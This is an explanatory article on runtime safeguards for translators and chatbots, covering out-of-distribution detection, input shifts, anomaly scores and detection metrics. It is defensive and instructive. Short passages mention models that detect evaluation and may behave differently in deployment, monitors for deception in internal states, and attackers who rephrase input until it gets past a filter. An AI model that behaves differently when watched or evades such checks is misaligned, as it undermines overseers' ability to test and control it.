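# Runtime safeguards for translators, chatbots and other deployed language systems

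## What a runtime safeguard does

A runtime safeguard is a check that runs while a language system is in use and can change, withhold or reroute what the user receives. Vendors often call it a guardrail. Translators, summarisers and chatbots need such checks because people send them text that the developers never planned for, and the systems respond to it anyway, usually in fluent prose.

Two recorded failures show the problem. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) gave Catalan sentences to a model that translates Spanish into English. Catalan is closely related to Spanish, but the model had not been trained on it. Given "Ahir a la nit vàrem treballar fins a les deu" (last night we worked until ten), it returned the sentence unchanged. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser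 on BBC articles and then ran it on CNN articles. It often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted", including for a story about a man in Kansas City who fled the police by jumping into a creek and another about a skull-shaped potato crisp.

Anyone can see that these outputs are wrong. Other Catalan sentences came out half translated ("Moltes congrats!"), and the Catalan for "This is a fish" became a long run of the letter A. The most troubling case may be a sentence meaning "He who lies will steal", which the model translated as "The one who's mindless, he'll steal". That is passable English, so a reader who doesn't know Catalan can't tell that it is wrong.

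### Why the model answers anyway

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the input and whatever output exists so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the output, and repeats the computation for the next position. For an input x and an output y of T tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product of the single steps:

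p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

This procedure has no built-in way to decline. The probabilities sum to one whatever the input is, so there is always a next token to pick. A chatbot can learn to write "I don't understand", but it generates that reply like any other text, and only where training has made it likely. Each new token depends on the ones before it, and training has fitted the model to a very large number of well-formed sentences, so the output tends to be coherent English even when it no longer relates to the input. Ren and colleagues argue that unfamiliar input is more dangerous for a model that generates text than for a classifier, which only picks a label. An early wrong token becomes part of the context for every later one, so errors grow, and a system that can write any text has many more ways of being wrong.

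In this field, an input is "unfamiliar" if it differs statistically from the training distribution, the overall pattern of text from which the developers drew their examples. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), while inputs that are statistically like that text are called in-distribution. Standard evaluations assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but users' inputs may come from a different one.

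The boundary is fairly clear for a Spanish-to-English model, which is one reason Darrin and colleagues chose specialised translators for most of their tests. It is much less clear for a large general chatbot, which may well have been trained on Catalan. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* that the training data of most large models are unavailable, so an outsider cannot say for certain whether a given test input is OOD.

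Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. The average of a text's vectors is its embedding, and similar texts tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Ren and colleagues compute one embedding for the input and another for the generated output, each from the last layer of the part of the model that handles that text. If a new article's embedding lies far from those of the training articles, the article is probably unfamiliar to the model. A safeguard can use either token probabilities or embeddings to detect problems, and the choice depends mostly on which of them the operator can access.

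### Score, threshold, response

Most runtime safeguards have the same three parts: a function that scores each input or output, a threshold, and an action triggered when the score crosses the threshold. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) filter, the score is an anomaly score a(x), which rises as the input x looks less like the training data, and the filter acts when a(x) exceeds the threshold γ. A list of banned words also fits this pattern, with a score of either 0 or 1.

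Darrin and colleagues scored each Catalan sentence by how far the model's token probabilities were from those it produces on ordinary Spanish. The sentence about working until ten scored 1.23. "Austràlia no és Àustria" scored 0.82, and the model translated it as "Austràlia is not Austria", which is flawed but usable. With an illustrative threshold of γ = 1.0, the safeguard would withhold the first translation and show the second.

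The simplest response is abstention, or withholding the model's output. Ren and colleagues write that a product can do this by hiding the generated text or switching off the summary or translation feature. A system can also ask the user again or pass the case to a person. Ren and colleagues also built a score that predicts poor summaries. Both of the copyright summaries were among the three CNN and Daily Mail examples it ranked worst, so a safeguard using that score would have withheld them first.

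The threshold is hard to choose because the operator rarely has a sample of the inputs that the filter is supposed to catch. Darrin and colleagues set theirs from training data alone, so that at least 80% of in-distribution inputs pass. That can mean holding back one acceptable request in five, which is a lot for a public translator. The direction of the score also varies between papers. Huang and colleagues use a confidence score, where a high value means the input is familiar and the monitor flags whatever falls below γ. If a high value means unfamiliar instead, the rule is the same except that the monitor flags whatever is above the threshold.

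An operator can add, adjust or remove a runtime safeguard without retraining the model, because the safeguard does not change the model's parameters. Safety training, by contrast, changes the parameters before release, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of sample outputs guide further training.

Tests before release also come earlier, and they assess the system as a whole but do not act on the individual requests that users send later. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests cannot be enough because most take place in controlled settings that do not reproduce real use, and because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. They add that some models have detected that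 they were being evaluated, so those models may behave differently in deployment.

Runtime checks do not replace the other two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats every single technique as fallible and describes "defence-in-depth", in which a developer combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitoring. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model whose output could be any text of finite length, a program can enforce a policy with no misses or false alarms if and only if some algorithm can check that policy correctly on every output. An algorithm can do this for "Never print this phone number", but not for "Never print a program that would run forever", because no algorithm can determine whether every possible program would run forever. The proof does not show how often a real guard errs, which is what matters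 for most deployed systems.

### Where the checks sit

A safeguard can act on the input, during generation, on the finished output, or on traffic as a whole. Out-of-distribution (OOD) filtering is one of several kinds of safeguard.

| Position | Safeguard | Question it asks | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | OOD filter | Is this input unlike the training data? | Token probabilities or embeddings; for some methods the input text alone |
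| Input | Scope check | Is this request part of the system's job? | Input text |
| Input | Harm filter | Does the request break the content policy? | Input text |
| During generation | Monitor of internal computation | Do the model's internal states show signs of deception or other trouble? | Internal states |
| Finished output | Quality estimation | Is this translation or summary good enough to show? | Source and output text; for some methods token probabilities too |
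| Finished output | Support check | Do the source text or supplied documents back up what the output claims? | Output text and the documents |
| Finished output | Harm filter | Does the output break the content policy? | Output text, often with the request |
| Traffic as a whole | Drift and misuse monitoring | Has the stream of requests changed, or does one user's pattern look like abuse? | Logs of requests and outputs |

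Some safeguards don't fit neatly into one position. Several OOD filters, for example, judge the input by the probabilities the model produces while writing its answer, so they cannot finish until the answer is complete.

What an operator can build often depends on the last column. Researchers call a method white-box if it uses the model's internal states, including embeddings, and black-box if it does not. Darrin and colleagues call their setting black-box because they use only the token probabilities. A company that rents a model through an online interface may not get even the token probabilities, and can then use only checks that work on text.

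Traffic monitoring is a borderline case of a runtime safeguard. Rao and colleagues count any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation as post-deployment monitoring, and they sort it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Much of this monitoring only produces a dashboard or a report. It becomes a runtime safeguard when it leads to action that affects the user, as when a developer ends service to someone whose requests show a pattern of misuse.

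Some designs give each check a separate duty. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, uses an input check for admission, a classifier of the user's intent for routing, retrieval of relevant knowledge for evidence, and an output check for release. This separation is useful because people often confuse the four questions in the table: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether it is outside the system's job, whether the output is bad, and whether it is harmful.

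Whether an input is unfamiliar, outside the system's job, likely to be mishandled or harmful are separate questions. A request for a pasta recipe is outside a bank chatbot's job, even though the language is ordinary. The Catalan sentence about working late was unfamiliar to the Spanish model but harmed nobody. A routine Spanish sentence can still be mistranslated, and a request for help with a burglary can be written in plain English. An OOD filter addresses only unfamiliarity. Operators use it as a stand-in for the other checks because, according to Huang and colleagues, people commonly believe that a model cannot be reliable on data that has drifted from its training set. How well the filter works as a substitute has to be measured.

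### Measuring a detector and a translation

Two metrics, AUROC and FPR95, appear in nearly every paper on OOD detection. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector gives a random OOD input a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. FPR95 (the false-positive rate at 95% detection) is the share of acceptable inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

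For example, the Spanish translator might receive five Spanish sentences with anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and five Catalan sentences with scores of 0.35, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The Catalan sentence has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible Catalan-Spanish pairs, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. The two exceptions pair the Catalan sentence at 0.35 with the Spanish sentences at 0.4 and 0.5. FPR95 requires the detector to catch at least 95% of the Catalan sentences, which here means all five. The threshold must therefore be just below 0.35, where the detector also flags two of the five Spanish sentences, so the FPR95 is 40%.

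A detector with an AUROC above 0.9 can still turn away a large share of good requests. For shifts in subject matter, such as medical text sent to a general translator, Darrin and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.85 without reference examples, and that detector has a false-positive rate of 62%.

Papers also differ on which class they call "positive". Ren and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, and the definitions above follow them. If in-distribution is the positive class instead, the threshold has to keep 95% of the Spanish sentences, and a false positive is a Catalan sentence that the detector accepts. In the example it accepts one in five, so the same detector and scores now give an FPR95 of 20%. AUROC stays the same as long as the direction of the score is also reversed. Even a single paper can be inconsistent. Darrin and colleagues make OOD the class of interest, but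 in their appendix they describe AUROC as the chance that an in-distribution input scores higher. Read literally, that would give the example detector an AUROC of 0.08 and make their own best results look like failures, so their figures make sense only if AUROC is the chance that an OOD input scores higher.

Translation quality needs its own measures. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict how good a new one is, and the version that both research groups test as a detector needs no reference. BLEU is crude on single sentences. The Spanish model returned the Catalan New Year greeting "Bon any nou!" untranslated and scored 15.97, although the greeting shares only the exclamation mark with "Happy New Year!" The mistranslated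 sentence about lying and stealing scored lower, at 12.22, although it got the part about stealing right.

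## The ways live input differs from training data

An input shift is a difference between the text a system receives in use and the text its developers trained it on. Shifts vary in how much they harm the output. In the RAINPROOF experiments, Darrin and colleagues gave translation systems a language closely related to the one they normally handle, and the average BLEU score fell from 60.5 to 18.3. When only the subject matter changed, the average fell from 46.9 to 43.3, though that average combines some large rises and falls.

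### Three things that can change

Let x be an input and y the correct output for it, which might be a translation, an answer or a category. The training examples follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes which inputs arrive and how often, and p(y | x) describes the right output for each of them.

The simplest shift changes only the input distribution, p(x). Suppose a hospital starts sending patient leaflets to a Spanish translation system trained on everyday sentences. Each sentence still has the same correct translation, but sentences that were rare or absent in training are now common.

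The mix of classes, p(y), can also change. Suppose a shop's chatbot sorts messages into billing and returns, and "I want my money back" makes up 10% of billing messages and 20% of returns messages. If 90% of all messages concern billing, the chance that a message with this wording is about a return is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.09), or about 18%. After Christmas, when half of all messages concern returns, the chance is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about 67%. The best label for the message changes from billing to returns, even though customers with each type of request write the same sentences as before.

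Finally, p(y | x) can change while the inputs stay the same. "Who is the prime minister?" can have a different correct answer after an election. A filter that examines only the input cannot catch this, because the question is identical. A change in the mix of classes is nearly as hard to detect from individual messages, but it shows up in counts over the whole stream, which drift tests use.

Live input usually differs from training data in several ways at once. When a shop launches a new product, customers use a name its chatbot has never seen and ask more questions about delivery, and the correct answer to "What is your latest model?" changes.

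### Background shift, semantic shift and distance

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) points out that researchers agree on the importance of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) text but not on its definition. It proposes two types. A background shift changes features that do not affect the label, such as genre or style, as when a classifier trained to tell good film reviews from bad ones is given restaurant reviews. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, typically because a new category has appeared. For example, a classifier trained only on sport and politics might be given an article about health.

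*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) connects this to the notation above. Background shifts, which the survey calls non-semantic, change p(x) and usually leave the set of labels unchanged, while semantic shifts change p(y) and usually add new labels. If training covered K categories, the survey groups everything new into one extra category, K + 1. The detector must put unfamiliar cases there and still classify the familiar ones correctly.

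Background shift and semantic shift call for different responses. A film-review classifier may well cope with restaurant reviews, so the usual aim under background shift is to make the model more robust. The sport-and-politics classifier has no correct label for the health article, so it needs a way to decline to label it. Arora and colleagues also found, across 14 pairs of English datasets, that the type of shift affects how two kinds of detector behave: those based on a model's confidence and those that estimate how probable the text is.

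The distinction between semantic shift and background shift fits translators and chatbots less well, because they have no fixed list of labels. For example, the Catalan sentence for "This is a fish" is hard to classify as input to a Spanish-to-English model. Its meaning is not new, which looks like background shift, but the model has never learned to translate the Catalan words into English. Researchers who study text generation tend to describe shifts by the source of the text and by its distance from the training data.

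Ren and colleagues call a dataset near or far on that basis. Their summariser was trained on BBC articles, so they counted articles from other news publishers as near, and online discussions and chat transcripts as far. They checked this by measuring vocabulary overlap, which is the number of distinct words that two datasets share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap with the training articles was 32.4% for held-out BBC articles, 31.1% for CNN and Daily Mail articles, and between 10.4% and 18.0% for the three far datasets.

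Human ratings of summaries fell as the input grew less like the training data. Ren and colleagues paid people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were about 3.5 for the BBC, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for informal stories from Reddit and 1.9 for chat transcripts. ROUGE-1, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary, fell much more sharply than the human ratings between the BBC and CNN, from 0.474 to 0.226. Much of that fall probably reflects house style, since the BBC reference summaries are usually one sentence long and the CNN ones run to several. A drop in an automatic score after a shift can therefore mean that the output got worse or that the reference answers look different.

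### A closely related language

A change in input language was the most damaging shift in the RAINPROOF tests. The Spanish translator scored 59.6 on Spanish, 15.7 on Catalan and 15.4 on Portuguese. A Dutch translator scored 62.4 on Dutch and 23.8 on Afrikaans, which descends from Dutch.

Because Catalan resembles Spanish, the model translates the words that look Spanish, sometimes wrongly, and copies the rest. Given a Catalan sentence about a cola that has gone flat and doesn't taste good, it produced "This tail s'ha esbravat i no tea bon gust". In Spanish, "cola" can mean "tail" and "té" means "tea", but in Catalan "té" means "has". The model also translated the Catalan for "very strange letter" as "molt estranya card", and the Catalan for half past six, literally "two quarters of seven", as "two quarts of set".

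Dialects also differ from training data, but more gradually. A regional variety of Spanish may differ from the training text in only a few words per sentence, so there is no clear point at which it stops being in-distribution. Some languages hardly appear in the training data. Darrin and colleagues note that large language models typically train on around 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Newer models may cover more, but users of a public chatbot can write in any of them.

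### New subjects and rough writing

The effect of a new subject is much less predictable. In the table, the BLEU scores for translation into English come from Darrin and colleagues, and those for English to French come from Ren and colleagues, who used 1,000 sentence pairs for each test set.

| Translator | BLEU on familiar text | Shifted text | BLEU on shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 59.6 | Catalan | 15.7 |
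| Spanish to English | 59.6 | Portuguese | 15.4 |
| Dutch to English | 62.4 | Afrikaans | 23.8 |
| Spanish to English | 59.6 | Parliamentary text | 33.2 |
| Spanish to English | 59.6 | Medical text | 59.4 |
| German to English | 34.1 | Parliamentary text | 28.4 |
| German to English | 34.1 | Medical text | 52.2 |
| English to French | 41.8 | Legal text | 53.8 |
| English to French | 41.8 | Medical text | 34.2 |
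| English to French | 41.8 | Reddit comments | 32.0 |
| English to French | 41.8 | IT text | 28.3 |
| English to French | 41.8 | Film and TV subtitles | 22.8 |
| English to French | 41.8 | The Koran | 12.9 |

The mild average loss under domain shift combines a collapse on Spanish parliamentary text, a smaller loss on German parliamentary text, no real change on Spanish medical text and a gain of 18 points on German medical text. An operator of the Spanish translator who read only the average would conclude that a change of subject is harmless and miss the collapse on parliamentary text.

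Some of the variation comes from BLEU itself. Medical documents repeat set phrases, which makes it easier to match the reference word for word, and a passage of scripture has many acceptable French translations that share few words with the reference. But medical text also produced three different results with three translators, so it can't be treated as a single kind of shift. How far a text is from the training data depends on both the text and the translator, and one translator may have trained on much more medical writing than another.

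Text from the public also commonly differs from training data in its misspellings, slang and missing punctuation. The Reddit comments in the table come from a dataset assembled for its noisy writing. They share 31.4% of their distinct words with the training data, the lowest proportion of any test set that Ren and colleagues used. Held-out text from the training source shares 45.4%. The translator still did far better on the Reddit comments than on the Koran (32.6% shared) or the subtitles (38.6%), so counting unfamiliar words is a weak way to predict how much translation quality will suffer. A misspelt word may matter very little in an otherwise simple sentence, while a subtitle made up of common words can be hard to translate because the translator doesn't have the rest of the scene.

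Noise can also affect only part of a document. Ren and colleagues found a news article with embedded tweets and emojis in which the tweets, but not the surrounding article, differed from the training text. A single label for the whole input does not show this difference.

### Conversations, instructions and time

A chatbot's live conversations may differ in kind from those it was trained on. Darrin and colleagues took a conversational model tuned on MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which one person plays an assistant helping the other with a task, and tested it on telephone calls, meetings, everyday small talk and acted scenes. They regard these shifts as smaller than a change of language, and their detectors were worse at spotting them. They did not measure reply quality, so their work doesn't show how much such a shift worsens the replies. The low ratings for summaries of chat transcripts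 suggest that the harm can be considerable, although those summaries came from a model built for news articles.

A request can also pose an unfamiliar task. "List every promise in this contract, sorted by who would be angriest if it were broken" uses only ordinary words, but a model that has read thousands of contracts may never have trained on that task. Darrin and colleagues leave new types of instruction to future work. The closest match in the earlier scheme is a semantic shift, since the model may have no good way to produce a correct output. An unfamiliar task is not necessarily out of scope, because scope depends on what the operator built the system to do.

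Lang and colleagues point out that new tasks may also appear over time, because the world keeps changing after a large model's knowledge cut-off. All three parts of the distribution can change too: people coin words, the popular subjects change, and old questions get new answers. The translation results are only weak evidence of how much these changes lower translation quality. The English-to-French model scored 39.8 on a news test set from 2014, and 37.9 and 30.9 on two sets of news discussions from 2015. The 2015 sets differ from the 2014 set in genre as well as date, and their scores are seven points apart, so these results can't isolate the effect of time.

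### Very long conversations

A translator usually receives one sentence or document and then starts afresh, whereas a chatbot's input grows with each turn. At the tenth turn, the model reads the user's ten messages and its own nine replies, so part of the input is text it wrote itself. If it misread the request at the third turn, the mistake is still there at the tenth, and later replies may build on it. Ren and colleagues warn that errors grow from token to token within one output, and the same plausibly happens from turn to turn. A conversation that has gone wrong for an hour may resemble little in the training data, even if each message in it is unremarkable.

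Long conversations also weaken some checks. An embedding is an average over tokens, so a final message of 50 tokens contributes only 1% of the embedding of a 5,000-token conversation. A check on that embedding could easily miss an abrupt change of subject or a message in another language. Scoring only the newest message avoids this problem but misses anything that depends on earlier turns, such as a request split into innocent-looking pieces.

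Neither Ren and colleagues nor Darrin and colleagues varied the length of a conversation, so their results do not show how quickly replies or safeguards deteriorate over many turns. A safeguard that performs well on single messages needs separate tests on conversations of realistic length.

### Text written to defeat the system

The shifts described so far are accidental. People who enter Catalan into a Spanish translator are not trying to confuse it, and they write the same sentences whatever filter the operator installs. An attacker, however, can adapt the text to the defence, for example by rephrasing strange-looking input in ordinary language if it triggers an alarm. If the filter visibly refuses each attempt, the attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

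Attack text has no fixed distribution that a developer could sample once and test against. It may be a string of odd characters, far from the training data by any measure, or a polite paragraph that is statistically unremarkable. A good result on medical documents or Reddit comments is no evidence that a detector will withstand someone trying to beat it.

### When the "unfamiliar" text is familiar

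Ren and colleagues included legal text among their out-of-distribution test sets for the English-to-French translator. None of the nine scores they compared reliably distinguished it from held-out text from the training source. AUROC values ranged from 0.355 to 0.511, so the best score was barely better than chance, and the worst tended to rank legal text as more familiar than the held-out text.

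Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing vocabulary. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% also appeared in a sample of the training data, more than for any other test set and more than the 45.4% for held-out text from the training source. The overlap in four-word sequences was slightly lower than for the held-out text, at 1.1% against 1.3%. The most likely explanation is that the training data already contained a good deal of formal, official prose.

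The translator also did better on legal text than on anything else, with a BLEU score of 53.8 against 41.8 for the held-out text. Legal text also scored highest on BLEURT, a neural quality measure. If the filter is meant to stop bad translations, letting the legal text through was correct. It looks like a failure only because the experiment counts every sentence from a different collection as out-of-distribution.

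That is a problem for the whole research area, because most experiments define OOD in this way. Researchers train on one dataset, test on another and label each input as OOD or not according to which dataset it came from. The method is convenient and often reasonable, as with Catalan, but it measures whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. A detector can therefore score worse for correctly treating two similar datasets as alike.

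Darrin and colleagues tested NLLB (No Language Left Behind), a translation model that covers a very large number of languages and must be told the language of the source text. Since they could hardly find a language it didn't cover, they gave it text in one language while declaring another. They concluded that these inputs were not really out-of-distribution. The model covered the language, but the setting was wrong. An operator would want to catch that error, but comparing the input with the training data is the wrong way to do it. Checking the declared language against the text would be simpler.

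### What is the training distribution of a web-trained model?

Researchers can download and inspect the Spanish translator's training set, nearly all of which is Spanish paired with English. Darrin and colleagues warn that defining an out-of-distribution (OOD) language is risky for multilingual and conversational models.

The definition is harder to apply to a large chatbot, partly because developers train it in stages and the data for each stage has its own distribution. They often start with a huge collection of web text, then use examples of instructions and good responses, and then people's judgements of the chatbot's answers. A Catalan poem may be ordinary by the standards of the first stage and very unusual by those of the second, so calling an input "unlike the training data" is ambiguous unless we specify which stage's data we mean.

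The web stage of training is also so broad that a model won't necessarily perform well on inputs within its distribution. For example, a model may have read a few hundred pages in a small language among billions in English. Those pages are part of the training distribution, but the model may still handle the language badly. It is more useful to measure how much similar text the model saw. Because that amount is a matter of degree, any cutoff between inputs in and out of distribution is a choice.

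Even a language deliberately left out of training may appear in the training data. Darrin and colleagues used German as the unfamiliar language in a test on a larger model, BLOOMZ, because the BLOOM models it is based on had not been specifically trained on German. German could still have entered the data by accident, in quotations or on mixed-language web pages. The researchers' detectors separated German from the model's known languages much less well than they separated Catalan from Spanish. The detectors may have been weaker on this model, or German may have been less foreign to it than the experiment assumed, but the detection scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

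Huang and colleagues think an outsider can't be certain whether a model's training data covered a given kind of input. An outsider can test how well the model handles Catalan or contract law, but success may come from many similar examples or from skill carried over from related material, and failure may have causes other than missing data. The developer can search the training data for similar text, but still has to decide what counts as similar and how much is enough.

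Operators can work around the unknown distribution by replacing it with a sample they can see. For their specialised models, Ren and colleagues checked whether an input was closer to the model's training examples than to a broad sample of web text. This comparison works when the training examples are narrower than the web, but the operator learns very little from it if the model trained on the web as a whole, because the two samples are then much the same.

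An operator can instead collect a few thousand requests that its service has handled well and flag new requests that look unlike them. This clearly defines unusual input and needs no help from the model's developer. But the filter then measures whether a request is unusual for the service, and its subject may be well covered in the model's training data.

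## Scoring how far an input lies from the training data

Researchers usually compute the anomaly score for an out-of-distribution (OOD) filter either from token probabilities or from the distance between a text's embedding and the embeddings of familiar text.

Most of these scores began as tools for classifiers. A text generator makes a new choice at every token, and Darrin and colleagues note that it has about a hundred times as many options as a typical classifier. The per-token scores therefore have to be combined, usually by averaging. Darrin and colleagues also tried the minimum, maximum and standard deviation, without interesting results.

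In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in the output, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pₜ(i) is the probability of token i at step t.

### Scores from token probabilities

The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the model's favourite token. Averaged over the output and turned into an anomaly score, it becomes:

a(x) = 1 − (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ pₜ(i)

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a step with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.03, and a step with (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.6. The score depends only on the top token's probability, so (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) also scores 0.6.

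Perplexity uses the probability of each token the system actually wrote, which is not always the favourite:

a(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Dividing by T normalises for length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty such tokens about one in a million, so any long answer would look unusual without the division. Dividing by T gives both answers a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

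Energy uses the raw scores that the model computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. If zₜ(i) is the raw score of token i and τ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low, then:

a(x) = −(τ/T) Σₜ log Σᵢ exp(zₜ(i)/τ)

If the raw scores at one step are (5, 1, 1, 1) and τ = 1, softmax gives the first token a probability of 0.95, and the energy is −5.05. Raw scores of (9, 5, 5, 5) produce the same probabilities but an energy of −9.05, which counts as more familiar. The method assumes that familiar inputs tend to produce larger raw scores. An operator who receives only probabilities can't use it, because the energy is calculated from the raw scores. Darrin and colleagues object that energy measures the total size of the scores but not how they are spread over the tokens.

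### Mahalanobis distance

Embedding scores start from a cloud of points, one for each training example. Ren and colleagues fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to this cloud. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding h is:

MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)

Strictly, this is the square of the distance. It measures how far h is from the centre relative to the normal spread in that direction. For example, if embeddings have two coordinates with mean (0, 0) and a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 4 and 0.25, the standard deviation is 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard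 deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, while the second is four standard deviations away.

Ren and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the reference outputs, the summaries or translations that came with the training data. A new input's distance from the first Gaussian is available before the model writes anything, but the output's distance from the second requires the finished text.

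### Subtracting the distance from ordinary text

The relative Mahalanobis distance adds a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance C₀, fitted to a large and varied sample of text. The score is the difference between the two distances:

RMD(h) = MD(h; μ, C) − MD(h; μ₀, C₀)

Suppose this background Gaussian also has its mean at (0, 0), and its covariance matrix has 4 in both diagonal entries. The point (0, 2) is 16 from the training data and 1 from the background, so its relative distance is 15. The point (8, 0) is 16 from both, so its relative distance is 0. The plain distance is the same for the two points, but the relative distance is higher for (0, 2), which is unusual for this system but normal for text in general.

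Ren and colleagues read a positive score as a sign that an input is OOD and a negative score as a sign that it is in-distribution. Zero is only a rough boundary, because the formula leaves out the constants that make each Gaussian's probabilities sum to one. In the example, the score is 0 at (8, 0), but the training Gaussian is still four times as dense there as the background Gaussian.

As background data, Ren and colleagues used 10,000 web documents for the summariser and 100,000 English-French pairs from the web for the translator. The output version also needs background outputs, which they got by running the model on the web text and embedding what it wrote. This avoids the need for human-written references and may also increase the contrast, because the model's outputs on unfamiliar text are more likely to be defective.

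An operator with two samples can also train a simple classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues did this with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and used the raw score for "background" as the anomaly score. The relative distance also becomes a weighted sum if both Gaussians have the same covariance, because the squared terms cancel.

### RAINPROOF's two scores

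RAINPROOF, the method of Darrin and colleagues, uses the whole probability distribution at each step but no embeddings. Its first score compares each distribution with the uniform distribution u, in which every token has probability 1/V. The comparison uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter α:

D_α(p ‖ u) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α uᵢ^(1−α)

a(x) = (1/T) Σₜ D_α(pₜ ‖ u)

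As α approaches 1, this becomes the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. In the four-token vocabulary, the confident distribution (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) is 1.22 nats from uniform, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) is only 0.11 nats from it. A smaller α gives more weight to unlikely tokens. Darrin and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 and a temperature of 2. At α = 0.5, with no further temperature adjustment, the two example distributions score 0.88 and 0.06.

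The second score replaces the uniform distribution with examples. For each sentence in a reference set of familiar inputs, the operator runs the model and averages its distributions over all the steps. The result is a rough profile of the vocabulary that the model favoured for that sentence. A new input gets a profile p̄(x) in the same way, and its score is the divergence from the closest profile r in the reference set R:

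a*(x) = min over r in R of D_α(r ‖ p̄(x))

For example, suppose the reference profiles are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), and α approaches 1. A new profile of (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.04 nats from the first and passes easily. A profile of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) puts most of its weight on the fourth token, which has little weight in either reference profile, so it is 1.17 nats from both.

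Darrin and colleagues call this second score an information projection. One advantage is that a person can look up the reference sentence behind each decision. The nearest reference sentence to "Austràlia no és Àustria" was "La vida no es fácil" (life isn't easy), which has a similar structure. The nearest to the Catalan sentence about working until ten was "Dar gato por liebre", a Spanish idiom about passing off a cat as a hare. Enlarging the reference set beyond about 1,200 sentences made little difference in their tests.

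Each RAINPROOF score also has a version that uses the Fisher-Rao distance, (2/π) · arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), instead of the Rényi divergence. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

### Does the first RAINPROOF score flag confidence or doubt?

Darrin and colleagues score an input by how far the model's predictions diverge from a uniform distribution, and they classify it as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the score exceeds a threshold. The divergence is high when the model is confident, so this rule flags confident predictions. But they also describe the score as the model's average uncertainty, which suggests that a high score means the model is uncertain.

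The appendix doesn't resolve this. It reverses the description of AUROC and defines the Mahalanobis detector's score as 1/(1 + MD), which shrinks as an input gets further from the training data. But it counts high scores as flagged when calculating detection and false-alarm rates.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the detector flags confident predictions. Across all of Darrin and colleagues' translation tests, higher divergence scores went with lower BLEU (a correlation of −0.35), and removing the flagged inputs raised the average BLEU, so the detector must be removing the high scores. Those scores would mean the opposite if the program reversed the sign of the divergence before these calculations. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg*, part of a library of uncertainty measures, contains a version adapted from their program, and it has no such reversal.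 Its score rises as predictions become more peaked, and its documentation states that higher values indicate more uncertain samples.

The detector therefore almost certainly flags inputs on which the model is unusually confident, so "uncertainty" is a misleading name for what it measures. This might work because the Spanish translator often copied Catalan sentences word for word, and once a model has started copying, the next token is easy to predict.

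The library's code also subtracts the logarithm of the vocabulary size where the formula adds it. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking of inputs doesn't change. However, a threshold calculated from the formula would not work with the code. Before choosing a threshold for any of these scores, an operator should test the score on a few inputs known to be familiar or unfamiliar.

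### What each score requires

| Score | What it measures | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | How strongly the model favours its top token | The top probability at each step |
| Perplexity | How improbable the written tokens were | The probability of each written token |
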